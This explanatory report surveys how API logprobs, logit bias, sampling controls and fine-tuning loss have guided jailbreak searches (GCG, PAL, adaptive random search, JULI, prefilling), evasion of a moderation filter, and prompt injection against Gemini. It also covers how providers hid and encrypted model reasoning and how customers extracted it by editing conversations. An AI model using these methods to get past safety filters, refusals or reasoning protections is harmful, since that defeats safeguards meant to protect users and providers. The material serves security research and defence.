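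*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a signature based on the order in which a model ranks tokens. Hiding the exact probabilities would not remove this signature if the API still revealed the full order. The paper proves that forging it is ∃ℝ-hard, or at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This is a stronger guarantee than the ellipsoid signature offers, because the difficulty of finding an ellipsoid grows only as a fixed power of the hidden dimension. The proof covers only forging a model's parameters. For both signatures, it is not known whether someone could fake a single output without doing so. Any change to the model's weights also changes the ranking signature completely.

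## 2024 and 2025: log-probabilities as a guide for jailbreak search

Logprobs can also help an attacker find a jailbreak, because they show how close a failed attempt came to working. Suppose a model has a 0.001% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with a particular compliant word, and a small change to the prompt doubles that chance to 0.002%. The user will almost certainly see a refusal both times. But the word's logprob rises from −11.51 to −10.82, so a program can keep the change and try another. After 16 doublings, the word comes up about 66% of the time.

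Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and co-authors published in 2023, automates this search for models whose weights the attacker has. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the request and improves the suffix in rounds. In each round, GCG uses gradients, which estimate how changes to the input would affect the output, to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the model on the shortlisted versions and keeps the one that makes a chosen compliant opening most likely. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, but comparing the shortlisted versions requires only logprobs. In February 2024, two research teams used this fact to attack models through an API.

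### Searching through OpenAI's API

In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) used gradients from a different model, the open-weight Vicuna-7B, to shortlist changes to the prompt, then used the target's logprobs to choose among them. They tested 50 harmful requests, allowing up to 25,000 queries for each. Two of the researchers read the replies and counted only clearly harmful ones as successes. The team compared PAL with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's text replies.

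| Target | TAP success | TAP cost per jailbreak | PAL success | PAL cost per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 80% | $1.34 | 84% | $0.40 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 58% | $1.68 | 74% | $0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | $3.85 | 48% | $1.54 |

The paper's abstract compares PAL's results on both GPT-3.5 and Llama with a 4% success rate for the best earlier attack, but that figure applies only to Llama. On the older GPT-3.5 model, PAL and TAP differed by two requests out of 50, and TAP's developers had measured its success rate using a slightly different definition of success. PAL was clearly cheaper on every model, but it was much more successful only on the model that was hardest to jailbreak.

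The logprobs contributed more to the search than the gradients did. When Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the gradient-based shortlist with random changes, the attack still succeeded on 26% of requests to Llama-2-7B. In their tests, an improved version of GCG with full access to the same model produced the chosen opening for 94% of requests with gradients and 78% without them.

Hayase and colleagues used a similar search for the harder task of making a model output an exact harmful string. This could be dangerous if software acts on the model's output, for example by making a payment. They tried 574 strings on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and spent $80 in total. The attack produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. About 90% of the successful prompts worked again when retested.

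These results were only partly due to the search. The researchers' starting prompts produced 28% of the strings before any search took place. When they started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only 2 of the 20 strings they tried.

A test on open models gives better evidence that feedback from the target matters. Prompts that GCG had optimised only on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna produced none of the strings on the 7-billion-parameter version. When Hayase and colleagues also used the smaller model's logprobs to guide the search, the success rate was 38.8%. The two search algorithms weren't identical, so the comparison doesn't exactly measure the effect of the logprobs.

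Other numerical outputs can guide an attack in the same way. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks text for harmful content, returns a score for each category of harm. Hayase and colleagues used these scores to find a single suffix that kept 99.2% of 554 harmful strings from being flagged. Without a suffix, the service already missed about a third of the full set. The search took 2,000 free requests.

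### What OpenAI's changes did to these attacks

Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for tokens in the prompt, and both teams had to work around this restriction. An attacker could previously append the desired answer to a prompt and measure its probability in one request, but now had to measure it one token at a time. For answers of 18 tokens, PAL's 25,000 queries would have covered only 21 rounds of search. Sitawarin and colleagues saved queries by abandoning a candidate as soon as the model failed to produce the next token they wanted.

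Many of those tokens were also too unlikely to appear among the five visible logprobs, so both attacks used a logit bias to bring them into the list. OpenAI's change of March 2024 blocked this, and a paper published the following month described both attacks as ineffective because of it. Binary search still worked, but it takes about ten queries per token, while PAL took at most two.

### Searching with only the visible logprobs

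*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, April 2024) showed that an attacker didn't need logit bias. The researchers wrote a prompt template that made a compliant first word likely enough to appear among the 20 logprobs OpenAI returned. A program then made random changes to a suffix and kept those that raised the word's logprob. The attack didn't use gradients or a second model, and OpenAI's March change didn't affect it.

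The researchers tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest possible score for harmfulness. They reported results for the template alone and for the template with the search:

| Target | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
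| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo isn't in the table because the template alone worked on every request. The GPT-4o figures, which the researchers added in a later version of the paper, are for a template written for that model. With the standard template, GPT-4o refused every request and random search guided by logprobs barely helped, because the search needed a promising prompt to start from.

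The difference between the two columns overstates what the logprobs add. The search ran for up to 10,000 steps from each starting point, which gave the attacker many more attempts, some of which might have succeeded by chance. It also often started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, searching without such a suffix succeeded only half the time.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo's logprobs varied between identical requests, so the program sometimes kept changes that hadn't helped. They note that a reply with the highest score isn't necessarily useful to an attacker.

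### Attacking models that return no logprobs

Anthropic's API didn't return logprobs, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run the search on its Claude models. They first tried suffixes they had optimised on GPT-4. These worked on 96 to 100% of requests for four of the six Claude models and on none for the other two, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. One provider's logprobs can therefore help an attacker jailbreak another provider's model, but not reliably.

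Anthropic's API also let users write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature known as prefilling. The researchers combined it with their template and reached a 100% success rate on all six models without any search. The result for Claude 2.1 is less certain, because it took up to 100 attempts per request and GPT-4 wrongly counted some harmless replies as harmful. Prefilling lets an attacker write the compliant opening that the logprob search tries to produce. It exploits the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described.

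### Choosing each token of the reply

*JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) used logprobs to change the model's reply instead of the prompt. The attacker requests one token at a time and receives the five most likely candidates. A small neural network adjusts their logprobs to favour a harmful answer. The attacker's software then picks a token, adds it to the reply and sends the result back to the API. LINT, the 2023 method that also forced less likely tokens, needed the top 500 candidates.

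Five candidates are often enough because most of a harmful answer is easy for the model to predict. Across several models, Wang and colleagues found that more than 85% of the tokens in a set of harmful answers were among the model's top five candidates. In one example, the small network changed the probabilities mostly at the beginnings of sentences. They trained it on only 100 questions and answers, and its adjustments produced mostly gibberish without the target's logprobs, so the harmful knowledge came from the target model.

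The researchers tested JULI on two of Google's Gemini models. They reported average harmfulness scores instead of success rates, so the results aren't directly comparable with those above. One score is a standard rating out of 5, given by another model, and refusals get about 1. The other is the researchers' own rating, which gives more weight to useful information, and refusals get about 0.

| Target | Attack | Standard rating | Information rating |
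|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Forced compliant opening | 1.91 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FLIP | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | JULI | 4.19 | 3.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forced compliant opening | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FLIP | 3.13 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | JULI | 2.52 | 1.74 |

FLIP disguises the request and needs no logprobs. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat JULI on the standard rating and on a third measure, so JULI's advantage there depends on the researchers' own rating. They had some justification for preferring their rating, because it matched human judgements of 120 replies from open models much better than the standard one did. But they didn't check it against human judgements of Gemini's replies.

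On Gemini 2.5 Pro, JULI did better on every measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on more capable models because it draws on their knowledge. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two Gemini models.

Shortening the list of logprobs makes JULI less effective but doesn't stop it. On Llama-3-8B, the information rating fell from 3.05 with logprobs for the whole vocabulary to 2.21 with the top five. The paper calls this decrease insignificant, although it is more than a quarter. Training the model to resist jailbreaks had a larger effect. With five logprobs, JULI scored 0.75 against a version of Llama-3-8B with a defence called circuit breakers.

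### The fine-tuning loss as a substitute

An attacker may be able to get similar information from a provider that doesn't return logprobs. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by uploading example prompts with the outputs they want. During training, the service reports a loss, which measures how far the model is from producing those outputs. For a prompt $x$ and a desired output $y$, the usual loss is

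$$L(y \mid x) = -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the output before token $i$. This is the logprob of the whole output with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means that the model is more likely to write $y$.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the loss reported by Google's Gemini fine-tuning service to guide an attack. The service let customers make each training change so small that the model stayed practically the same, so the reported loss described the original model. The loss also included an unexplained amount that varied with the prompt, which made it a noisy guide. For long outputs, it was almost perfectly correlated with the logprobs. For short outputs, choosing by loss usually gave one of the better candidates, but not always the best.

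The researchers used this signal for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model reads for someone else. They took 40 injections from a public benchmark and searched for tokens to place around each one that would make the model more likely to obey it.

They also measured how much the signal contributed, by running the same search with random numbers in place of the loss:

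| Target | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with the real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the signal better than any other in these studies, because everything else stayed the same. The real loss added about 21 percentage points on each model, slightly more than half of the total improvement. The rest came from trying many variations and keeping the best, which an attacker can do with text replies alone. The benefit didn't carry over to every model. When Labunets and colleagues tried the injections optimised on Gemini 1.0 Pro on Gemini 2.0 Flash, those found with the real loss succeeded 86.5% of the time and those found with random numbers 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

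Fine-tuning was free at the time, and the other requests for all the experiments cost less than $10 in total. But the attack was slow, because each injection took 90 fine-tuning requests, or about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It also mostly failed when the injection was meant to send the user to a fake password-reset page, with success rates of about 10 to 20%.

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. Customers can no longer make the training changes as small as the attack requires, and the service processes at least four examples at a time, so an attacker can't match a loss to a single prompt. These limits also restrict ordinary customers, who use the same settings to control training. The researchers tested the attack only on Gemini, but they found that some other companies'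 fine-tuning settings could also allow it, or could have in the past.

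## September 2024 to December 2026: reasoning models lose their sampling controls

After March 2024, OpenAI's customers still had every sampling control, although a logit bias no longer affected the logprobs they saw. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that kept their reasoning hidden and accepted almost none of the controls. Two years later, Anthropic's leading models rejected any change to temperature, top-p or top-k. The predecessors of OpenAI's leading models had accepted such changes at only one setting, which the leading models no longer had.

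### OpenAI's reasoning models

During the o1 beta, OpenAI fixed temperature and top-p at 1 and didn't support logprobs. A copy of its *Reasoning models* guide from that time lists these restrictions as beta limitations, alongside missing features such as images, tools and system messages. OpenAI said it would add support for some of what was missing.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 17 December 2024 the company released o1 itself, with developer messages (its replacement for system messages) and a new parameter for reasoning effort. The release did not restore the sampling controls. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed temperature, top-p, logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on o1 and o3-mini, and later on o3, o4-mini and o3-pro. OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025.

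Logit bias may have lasted longer than the other controls on OpenAI's own API. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI o1 streaming now available + API access for tiers 1–5*, a user reported that o1 still accepted logit bias, but that a positive bias could stop the model from ever finishing its reasoning. The software probably applied the bias at every step, including during the hidden reasoning, so the model could keep choosing a strongly favoured token over the marker that ends the reasoning. The customer would then pay for hidden text up to the length limit and get no answer.

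OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a request to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano raises an error if it includes temperature, top-p or logprobs. Developers in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that GPT-5 nano did accept a temperature of 1, but no other value. One of them also tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a related model without reasoning, which accepted temperature, top-p and logit bias but rejected logprobs.

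OpenAI partly lifted these restrictions with GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025. The model added an effort setting, "none", which turned reasoning off and was the default. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept temperature, top-p and logprobs at that setting, but return an error if a request uses them at any other. OpenAI doesn't mention logit bias in this rule.

Access to logprobs seems to have shrunk further than this rule suggests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that a GPT-5.2 request that had worked until a few days earlier now failed, even with effort set to "none". Another developer reported that GPT-5.4 returned an error when asked for a list of the most likely tokens. A different form of request returned the chosen token's logprob but an empty list of alternatives, which the developer thought was a bug. While it lasted, the lack of alternatives would have hindered the jailbreak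 searches of 2024, which relied on the logprob of a compliant word that the model hadn't chosen.

The default reasoning effort also changed from model to model. GPT-5.5, released to API customers on 24 April 2026, reasons at medium effort by default. A user complained in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that code which set a temperature without specifying effort worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.5. Customers could restore the temperature control by setting effort to "none", an option that GPT-5.6 still had in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*.

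OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns an error if run at effort "none", and that GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject the setting. If the rule for GPT-5.2 still applies, customers can't change the temperature of these models or read their logprobs. That is an inference from two separate rules, although a fairly safe one.

OpenAI is also retiring older models that accept the controls. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the main versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on which researchers had carried out many of the attacks described above. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still have no announced shutdown date, except for an early version of GPT-4o and the smallest version of GPT-4.1.

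### Anthropic's models

Anthropic had less to withdraw, because its API already lacked logit bias and logprobs. Customers could still adjust temperature, top-p and top-k until Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic says in its migration guide for Claude Opus 5 that any non-default value for these three parameters returns an error, as it did on Opus 4.7. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library dropped the parameters, so code that uses them fails before sending a request.

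Anthropic's restriction is broader than OpenAI's because it applies whether or not the model is reasoning. Opus 4.7 reasons only if the customer turns reasoning on, and Opus 5 lets the customer turn it off at all but the two highest effort levels. Anthropic's instructions include no exception for requests with reasoning turned off.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, always reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four changes that can break software written for Opus 5. None of them concerns temperature, top-p or top-k, so the error almost certainly still applies.

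### The restrictions by model

In this table, "reported" marks a result from a user's test, and "presumably" an inference from a provider's other rules. OpenAI's API has no top-k parameter, so its entries in that column refer to top-p.

| Released | Model | Temperature | Top-p and top-k | Logit bias | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | fixed at 1 | fixed at 1 | accepted (reported) | refused |
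| December 2024 to June 2025 | o1, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini, o3-pro | refused | refused | refused on Azure | refused |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | refused | refused | no stated rule | refused |
| 2025 | gpt-5-chat-latest (no reasoning) | accepted (reported) | accepted (reported) | accepted (reported) | refused (reported) |
| November and December 2025 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | only at effort "none" | only at effort "none" | no stated rule | only at effort "none" |
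| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | only at effort "none" (reported) | only at effort "none" (reported) | no stated rule | chosen token only (reported) |
| From September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | presumably refused | presumably refused | no stated rule | presumably refused |
| April and July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | default only | default only | never offered | not offered |
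| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | presumably default only | presumably default only | never offered | not offered |

Providers can return logprobs from reasoning models. The JULI attack of 2025 used logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that reasons before it answers. A provider's API rules also matter less when it publishes the model's weights. Anyone who runs one of DeepSeek's open R1 models can choose the temperature, as *SafeChain* did.

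### Reasoning effort as a replacement

OpenAI suggests that customers who can no longer set a temperature use reasoning effort, verbosity, or a cap on the number of tokens instead. It presents these settings as ways "to achieve similar results", but they control different things. Temperature changes how the software chooses among possible next tokens. Effort changes how long the model reasons before it answers, and verbosity changes how long the answer is.

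Temperature also has an exact formula, which effort lacks. Anyone who knows the logits can calculate the effect of a temperature of 0.5 in the same way for every model. OpenAI describes effort as a guide to how much the model should think, and the model still spends fewer tokens on easy tasks. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. It also warns that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, and advises customers to repeat their tests when they switch models.

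OpenAI and Anthropic have gradually made reasoning effort the main control over their reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 had three levels: low, medium and high. OpenAI added "minimal" with GPT-5, "none" with GPT-5.1, "xhigh" with GPT-5.2 and "max" with GPT-5.6. Anthropic used to let customers set a thinking budget in tokens, but Opus 4.7 and later models reject that too and accept only named levels.

The effort setting is much less useful to an attacker than the controls it replaced. An attacker can't use it to make a particular compliant opening more likely or to see how close a failed attempt came to success. It could still affect refusals indirectly, since a model that reasons less has less opportunity to identify a request as harmful.

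OpenAI also offers a partial replacement for logit bias. Developers can attach a grammar, a formal set of rules for valid text, to a tool that the model uses. The model's input to that tool must then follow the grammar, so a developer can, for example, require a valid database query. A grammar can ban or require words, as biases of −100 and 100 do, but it can't make a word merely more likely, as a smaller bias can. It also has no number that an attacker could raise gradually, so the binary search described earlier wouldn't work with it.

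### Training and output quality

OpenAI gives no reason for its rule in *Using GPT-5.2*, and Anthropic warns of the error on Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 in its instructions but doesn't explain it. The explanations below are therefore inferences, except where a company has commented on a closely related decision.

The simplest explanation is that reasoning models work best at the temperature used in their training. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates chains of reasoning and learns from the ones that succeed. If training always samples at a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities become suited to that setting, and a customer who chose another temperature would be using the model at a setting it wasn't trained on.

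Long reasoning makes this more important, because the model has more chances to make an error. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious slip at each token, it gets through 5,000 tokens without one about 61% of the time. If a higher temperature raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, that figure would fall to 0.7%. The real effect is probably smaller, because reasoning models learn to notice and correct their mistakes.

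OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 fits this explanation well because the controls work again when reasoning is turned off. Anthropic's rule fits less well because it applies with or without reasoning. Anthropic might have wanted one simple rule for each model, or might have concluded that other temperatures gave worse answers in general, but it hasn't said so.

A concern for output quality can't explain why providers removed logprobs, because reading a probability doesn't change the output. It also doesn't fully explain why they removed the temperature control. A provider could keep the hidden reasoning at a temperature of 1 and apply the customer's setting only to the visible answer. This is mathematically possible, though it would take extra engineering and the results might confuse customers.

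### Keeping the reasoning hidden

OpenAI has explained a related decision, to hide the reasoning itself from users. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the explanation from launch day. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. It said the model must be free to express its thoughts for this to work, so it couldn't train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it didn't want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison, who builds software on these models, took the last phrase to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning.

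This explains why customers can't read the reasoning, but OpenAI didn't connect it to temperature or logprobs. A connection to logprobs is plausible, because the reasoning comes before the visible answer, just as a hidden system prompt does, and an attacker might use prompt inversion to recover some of the reasoning from logprobs.

The danger is hard to estimate because the most accurate inversion results are for prompts of at most 64 tokens. An attack on thousands of tokens of reasoning might reveal the subject and a few distinctive words, but the visible answer would often reveal both anyway.

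Logit bias could threaten the secrecy of the reasoning more directly. If a bias applies to hidden steps, as the report about o1 implies, a customer might be able to use it to interfere with the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. The model might then write some of its reasoning where the customer can see it. No one has published a demonstration of this on OpenAI's models, and a provider could prevent it by refusing biases on the marker tokens.

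Providers guard the reasoning in other ways. OpenAI offers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and its guide *Reasoning models*, in a version from the time of GPT-5.5, warns that customers may have to verify their organisation before getting summaries from the latest models. Microsoft also restricted access to the summaries for o3 and o4-mini.

### Keeping tested safety behaviour in force

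A fixed temperature lets the provider test a model's safety under the same sampling conditions that every customer will use. Fixing top-p and top-k as well prevents attacks like the one in 2023, which varied all three settings.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this as a reason in the documents setting out the restrictions, and OpenAI's choice of 1 is some evidence that it wasn't the main one. A fixed temperature of 0 would make refusals more dependable. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, worked less well at 0 than at 1. Fixing the temperature at 1 removes the extra risk from unusual settings, but replies still vary, so an attacker can repeat a request hundreds of times and keep the best one.

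Both companies also rely on safeguards that don't depend on how the model picks its tokens. OpenAI runs classifiers, separate systems that look for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while GPT-5.6 generates a reply. They can pause the reply for several seconds to check it, or block it. Anthropic runs similar classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Classifiers can catch a harmful answer at any temperature setting, so providers have less need to control the temperature.

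The restrictions may do more to protect the model's weights. The extraction attacks of 2024 built up the logits for one prompt over many separate requests, so the text before the measured token had to stay the same each time. With a reasoning model, that text includes hidden reasoning $r$, which changes from one request to the next. If an attacker can see only which token $i$ begins the answer to a prompt $x$, repeated requests reveal an average over all the possible chains of reasoning:

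$$P(i \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(i \mid x, r)$$

Suppose half of the chains give a token a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The attacker measures the average, 0.5, which isn't the model's probability after any single chain. Such averages also don't follow the linear pattern that reveals the hidden dimension, because that pattern holds for the logits at one point in one text.

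At a temperature of 0, the reasoning would vary much less, and an attacker might be able to hold it nearly constant. Fixing the temperature at 1 therefore makes this kind of attack harder, whether or not OpenAI intended that. But this protection disappears if customers can turn the reasoning off. If GPT-5.2 uses the same last layer at every effort level, anything an attacker learns about that layer at "none" also applies when the model reasons. OpenAI removed "none" in GPT-6 Astra, which prevents attackers from using it this way.

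### Preserved thinking

Anthropic has given a security reason for a different restriction, called preserved thinking, which limits how customers can edit a conversation. Anthropic introduced it to make distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. Its terms prohibit customers from distilling Claude without permission.

The restriction concerns thinking blocks, the records of reasoning that Claude produces before it answers. Anthropic's API encrypts these blocks and sends them to the customer. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the customer's software sends the blocks back with each new request, along with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's servers decrypt them for the model, and the customer never sees the text.

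The weak point in this arrangement is that the model can read the decrypted reasoning and could repeat it, which would reveal it to a customer who hadn't broken the encryption. Until the change, a customer could take a block from one request and send it back with different text in front of it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, customers could get Claude to print the reasoning in its reply by editing the earlier conversation.

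Claude's API now checks whether the system prompt, the list of tools and every message before a thinking block are the same as when the model produced that block. If anything differs, the API returns an error. Developers can instead choose to have the API remove the affected blocks, but the model then answers without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Developers can still add new messages at the end, since those come after the block.

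Anthropic started with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 because it had seen the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The check applies to these accounts on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Someone who controls older accounts can therefore still edit conversations on the first four models.

The check also can't stop a customer from adding a new message that asks for the reasoning. As a separate defence, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may decline requests that push them to reproduce their reasoning, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". Preserved thinking makes this defence more useful because the model receives the request in its original context, not one that an attacker has rewritten.

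Anthropic also limits who can reuse a thinking block. On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the model can read a block only if it came from the same account or a linked one. Anthropic says this protects private information in the reasoning if a customer shares or leaks a conversation. It also says that if it bans an account for distillation, the owner can't easily move the collected conversations to a new account and continue there.

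Another rule limits which models can read each other's reasoning. Opus 5.5 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, but not from any Fable or Mythos model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5 on some platforms. Anthropic says such limits are meant to keep reasoning from its more advanced models away from less capable models with weaker safeguards. An attacker could presumably get those weaker models to repeat the reasoning more easily.

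OpenAI also encrypts reasoning and limits its reuse to models of the same family. Its rules on editing have been looser. The version of the guide from the time of GPT-5.5 allowed developers to shorten the earlier conversation, as long as they left everything after the user's last message unchanged.

### Distillation and logprobs

Anthropic says that distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts and commonly edit earlier messages. It says it is concerned that the copied model gains Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The company also has a commercial interest in preventing rivals from copying an expensive product cheaply. It gives no figures for how much reasoning the campaigns obtained by this method, so outsiders can't judge how large the problem was or how much the change has reduced it.

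Where a provider offers logprobs, they would be useful for distillation, because a model that learns from the probabilities gets much more information from each token. In the three-token example from the start, a single reply shows only that the model chose A. A list of logprobs also shows that B had a probability of 11.7% and C one of 1.6%. Estimating C's probability from replies alone, with a typical error of a tenth of its value, would take about 6,200 replies.

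Logprobs almost certainly played no part in the campaigns against Claude, because its API didn't return them. The campaigns Anthropic describes sought the text of Claude's reasoning, from which another model can learn to work through problems step by step. Removing logprobs can make copying less efficient, but it doesn't stop anyone from training on text.

Distillation is a weak explanation for why Claude lost its temperature, top-p and top-k controls. Someone collecting training data might vary the temperature to get more diverse answers, but could vary the prompts instead. Anthropic withdrew these controls about four months before preserved thinking took effect, and it cites distillation as a reason only for preserved thinking.

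## What users and auditors lose when the controls go

When a provider removes logprobs, logit bias or adjustable temperature, customers lose legitimate uses of these controls. Other features can replace some of these uses fairly well. Auditors probably lose the most, because they can use logprobs or a low temperature to check cheaply whether a provider has changed its model.

### Scoring answers and measuring confidence

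A developer who uses a model to sort customer messages may want to know whether it chose "refund" over "complaint" with a probability of 55% or 99%. A logprob shows this in one request, so the developer can pass the uncertain messages to a person. Without logprobs, the developer has to repeat the request and count how often the model chooses each label. At temperature 1, estimating a probability of 55% with a typical error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 replies.

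A single logprob would be less useful for a reasoning model. By the time the model writes "refund", its reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the word may have a probability near 1 even if another chain of reasoning would have ended in "complaint". Repeating the request reveals that variation, and this still works when the temperature is fixed at 1.

Researchers use logprobs to score fixed answers. In the theory-of-mind test, Street and colleagues combined the probabilities of the differently capitalised answers by calculating

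$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{\text{total probability of the forms of "true"}}{\text{total probability of the forms of "true" and "false"}}$$

They counted the answer as "true" if the result was above 50%. Choosing the single most likely candidate gave almost identical results, so plain text replies would probably have been enough to score this test, though they would not have shown how close each decision was.

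### Steering the output

Developers mostly use logit bias to ban words or to restrict a reply to a few labels, so they lose little if a provider offers grammars instead. Grammars can't replace smaller biases, and a paper from July 2026 tested how much those biases could achieve.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, adapted models by adding the same list of biases at every step of a reply. To find the biases, they let the unmodified model answer practice questions and checked each answer automatically. They then picked random positions in the answers and calculated a score for each token $y$:

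$$\hat Z(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum \frac{c}{P(y \mid \text{preceding text})}$$

Here $M$ is the number of positions, the sum covers those where $y$ appeared, and $c$ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. For a correct answer, a token that had a 1% chance of appearing adds 100 to the sum, while one that had a 50% chance adds 2. This weighting stops common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common. The bias for each token is the logarithm of its score plus a small constant, which limits the effect of scores based on little evidence. The researchers then shifted all the biases to average zero.

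The biases raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH, a set of 5,000 test problems, from 30.3% to 33.1%. Its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but with only 45 questions, that is a gain of three correct answers. Biases chosen to shorten answers instead made Llama's replies 8% shorter and Gemma-2-9B's 5% shorter, but barely changed the length of Qwen3-4B's. Conventional fine-tuning raised accuracy more and shortened replies much more.

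The gains are small because the biases can't adapt to the question. They made the model more likely to produce digits and mathematical formatting and to end its answer, and less likely to restate the question or turn the answer into a lesson. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the biases can't supply missing reasoning.

The paper's experiments used open-weight models, and the best results needed a bias for each of about 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's API accepts only 300. Even the 1.3% of biases that stood out as large number several times that limit. The paper therefore gives little evidence that customers of commercial APIs would lose much by giving up this use of logit bias.

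The evidence on temperature is mostly anecdotal. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, two users wanted opposite changes to settings they could not adjust. One expected the fixed settings to make the model's writing more repetitive, while the other thought the default temperature was too high and caused nonsensical writing.

### Detecting a changed model

Providers can alter a model without telling customers, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from 2025. Altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on three occasions, through rogue employees or a faulty update. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's replies worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

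A provider may save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. A company that resells access could replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. After either change, the results of safety tests on the original model might no longer apply.

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that the leaks they had found were partly a benefit, because customers could use them to detect such changes, which would build trust. A customer could also discover that a company was selling an open-weight model in breach of its licence, even if the company had added a hidden prompt. However, both checks need full sets of logits, which no known method can recover without logit bias.

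Later methods need much less access. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared only the text of replies:

1. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting about ten replies per prompt from each.
2. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which their tokens match.
3. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, the models may differ.
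4. The program shuffles the replies between the two groups many times to check whether chance could explain the gap.

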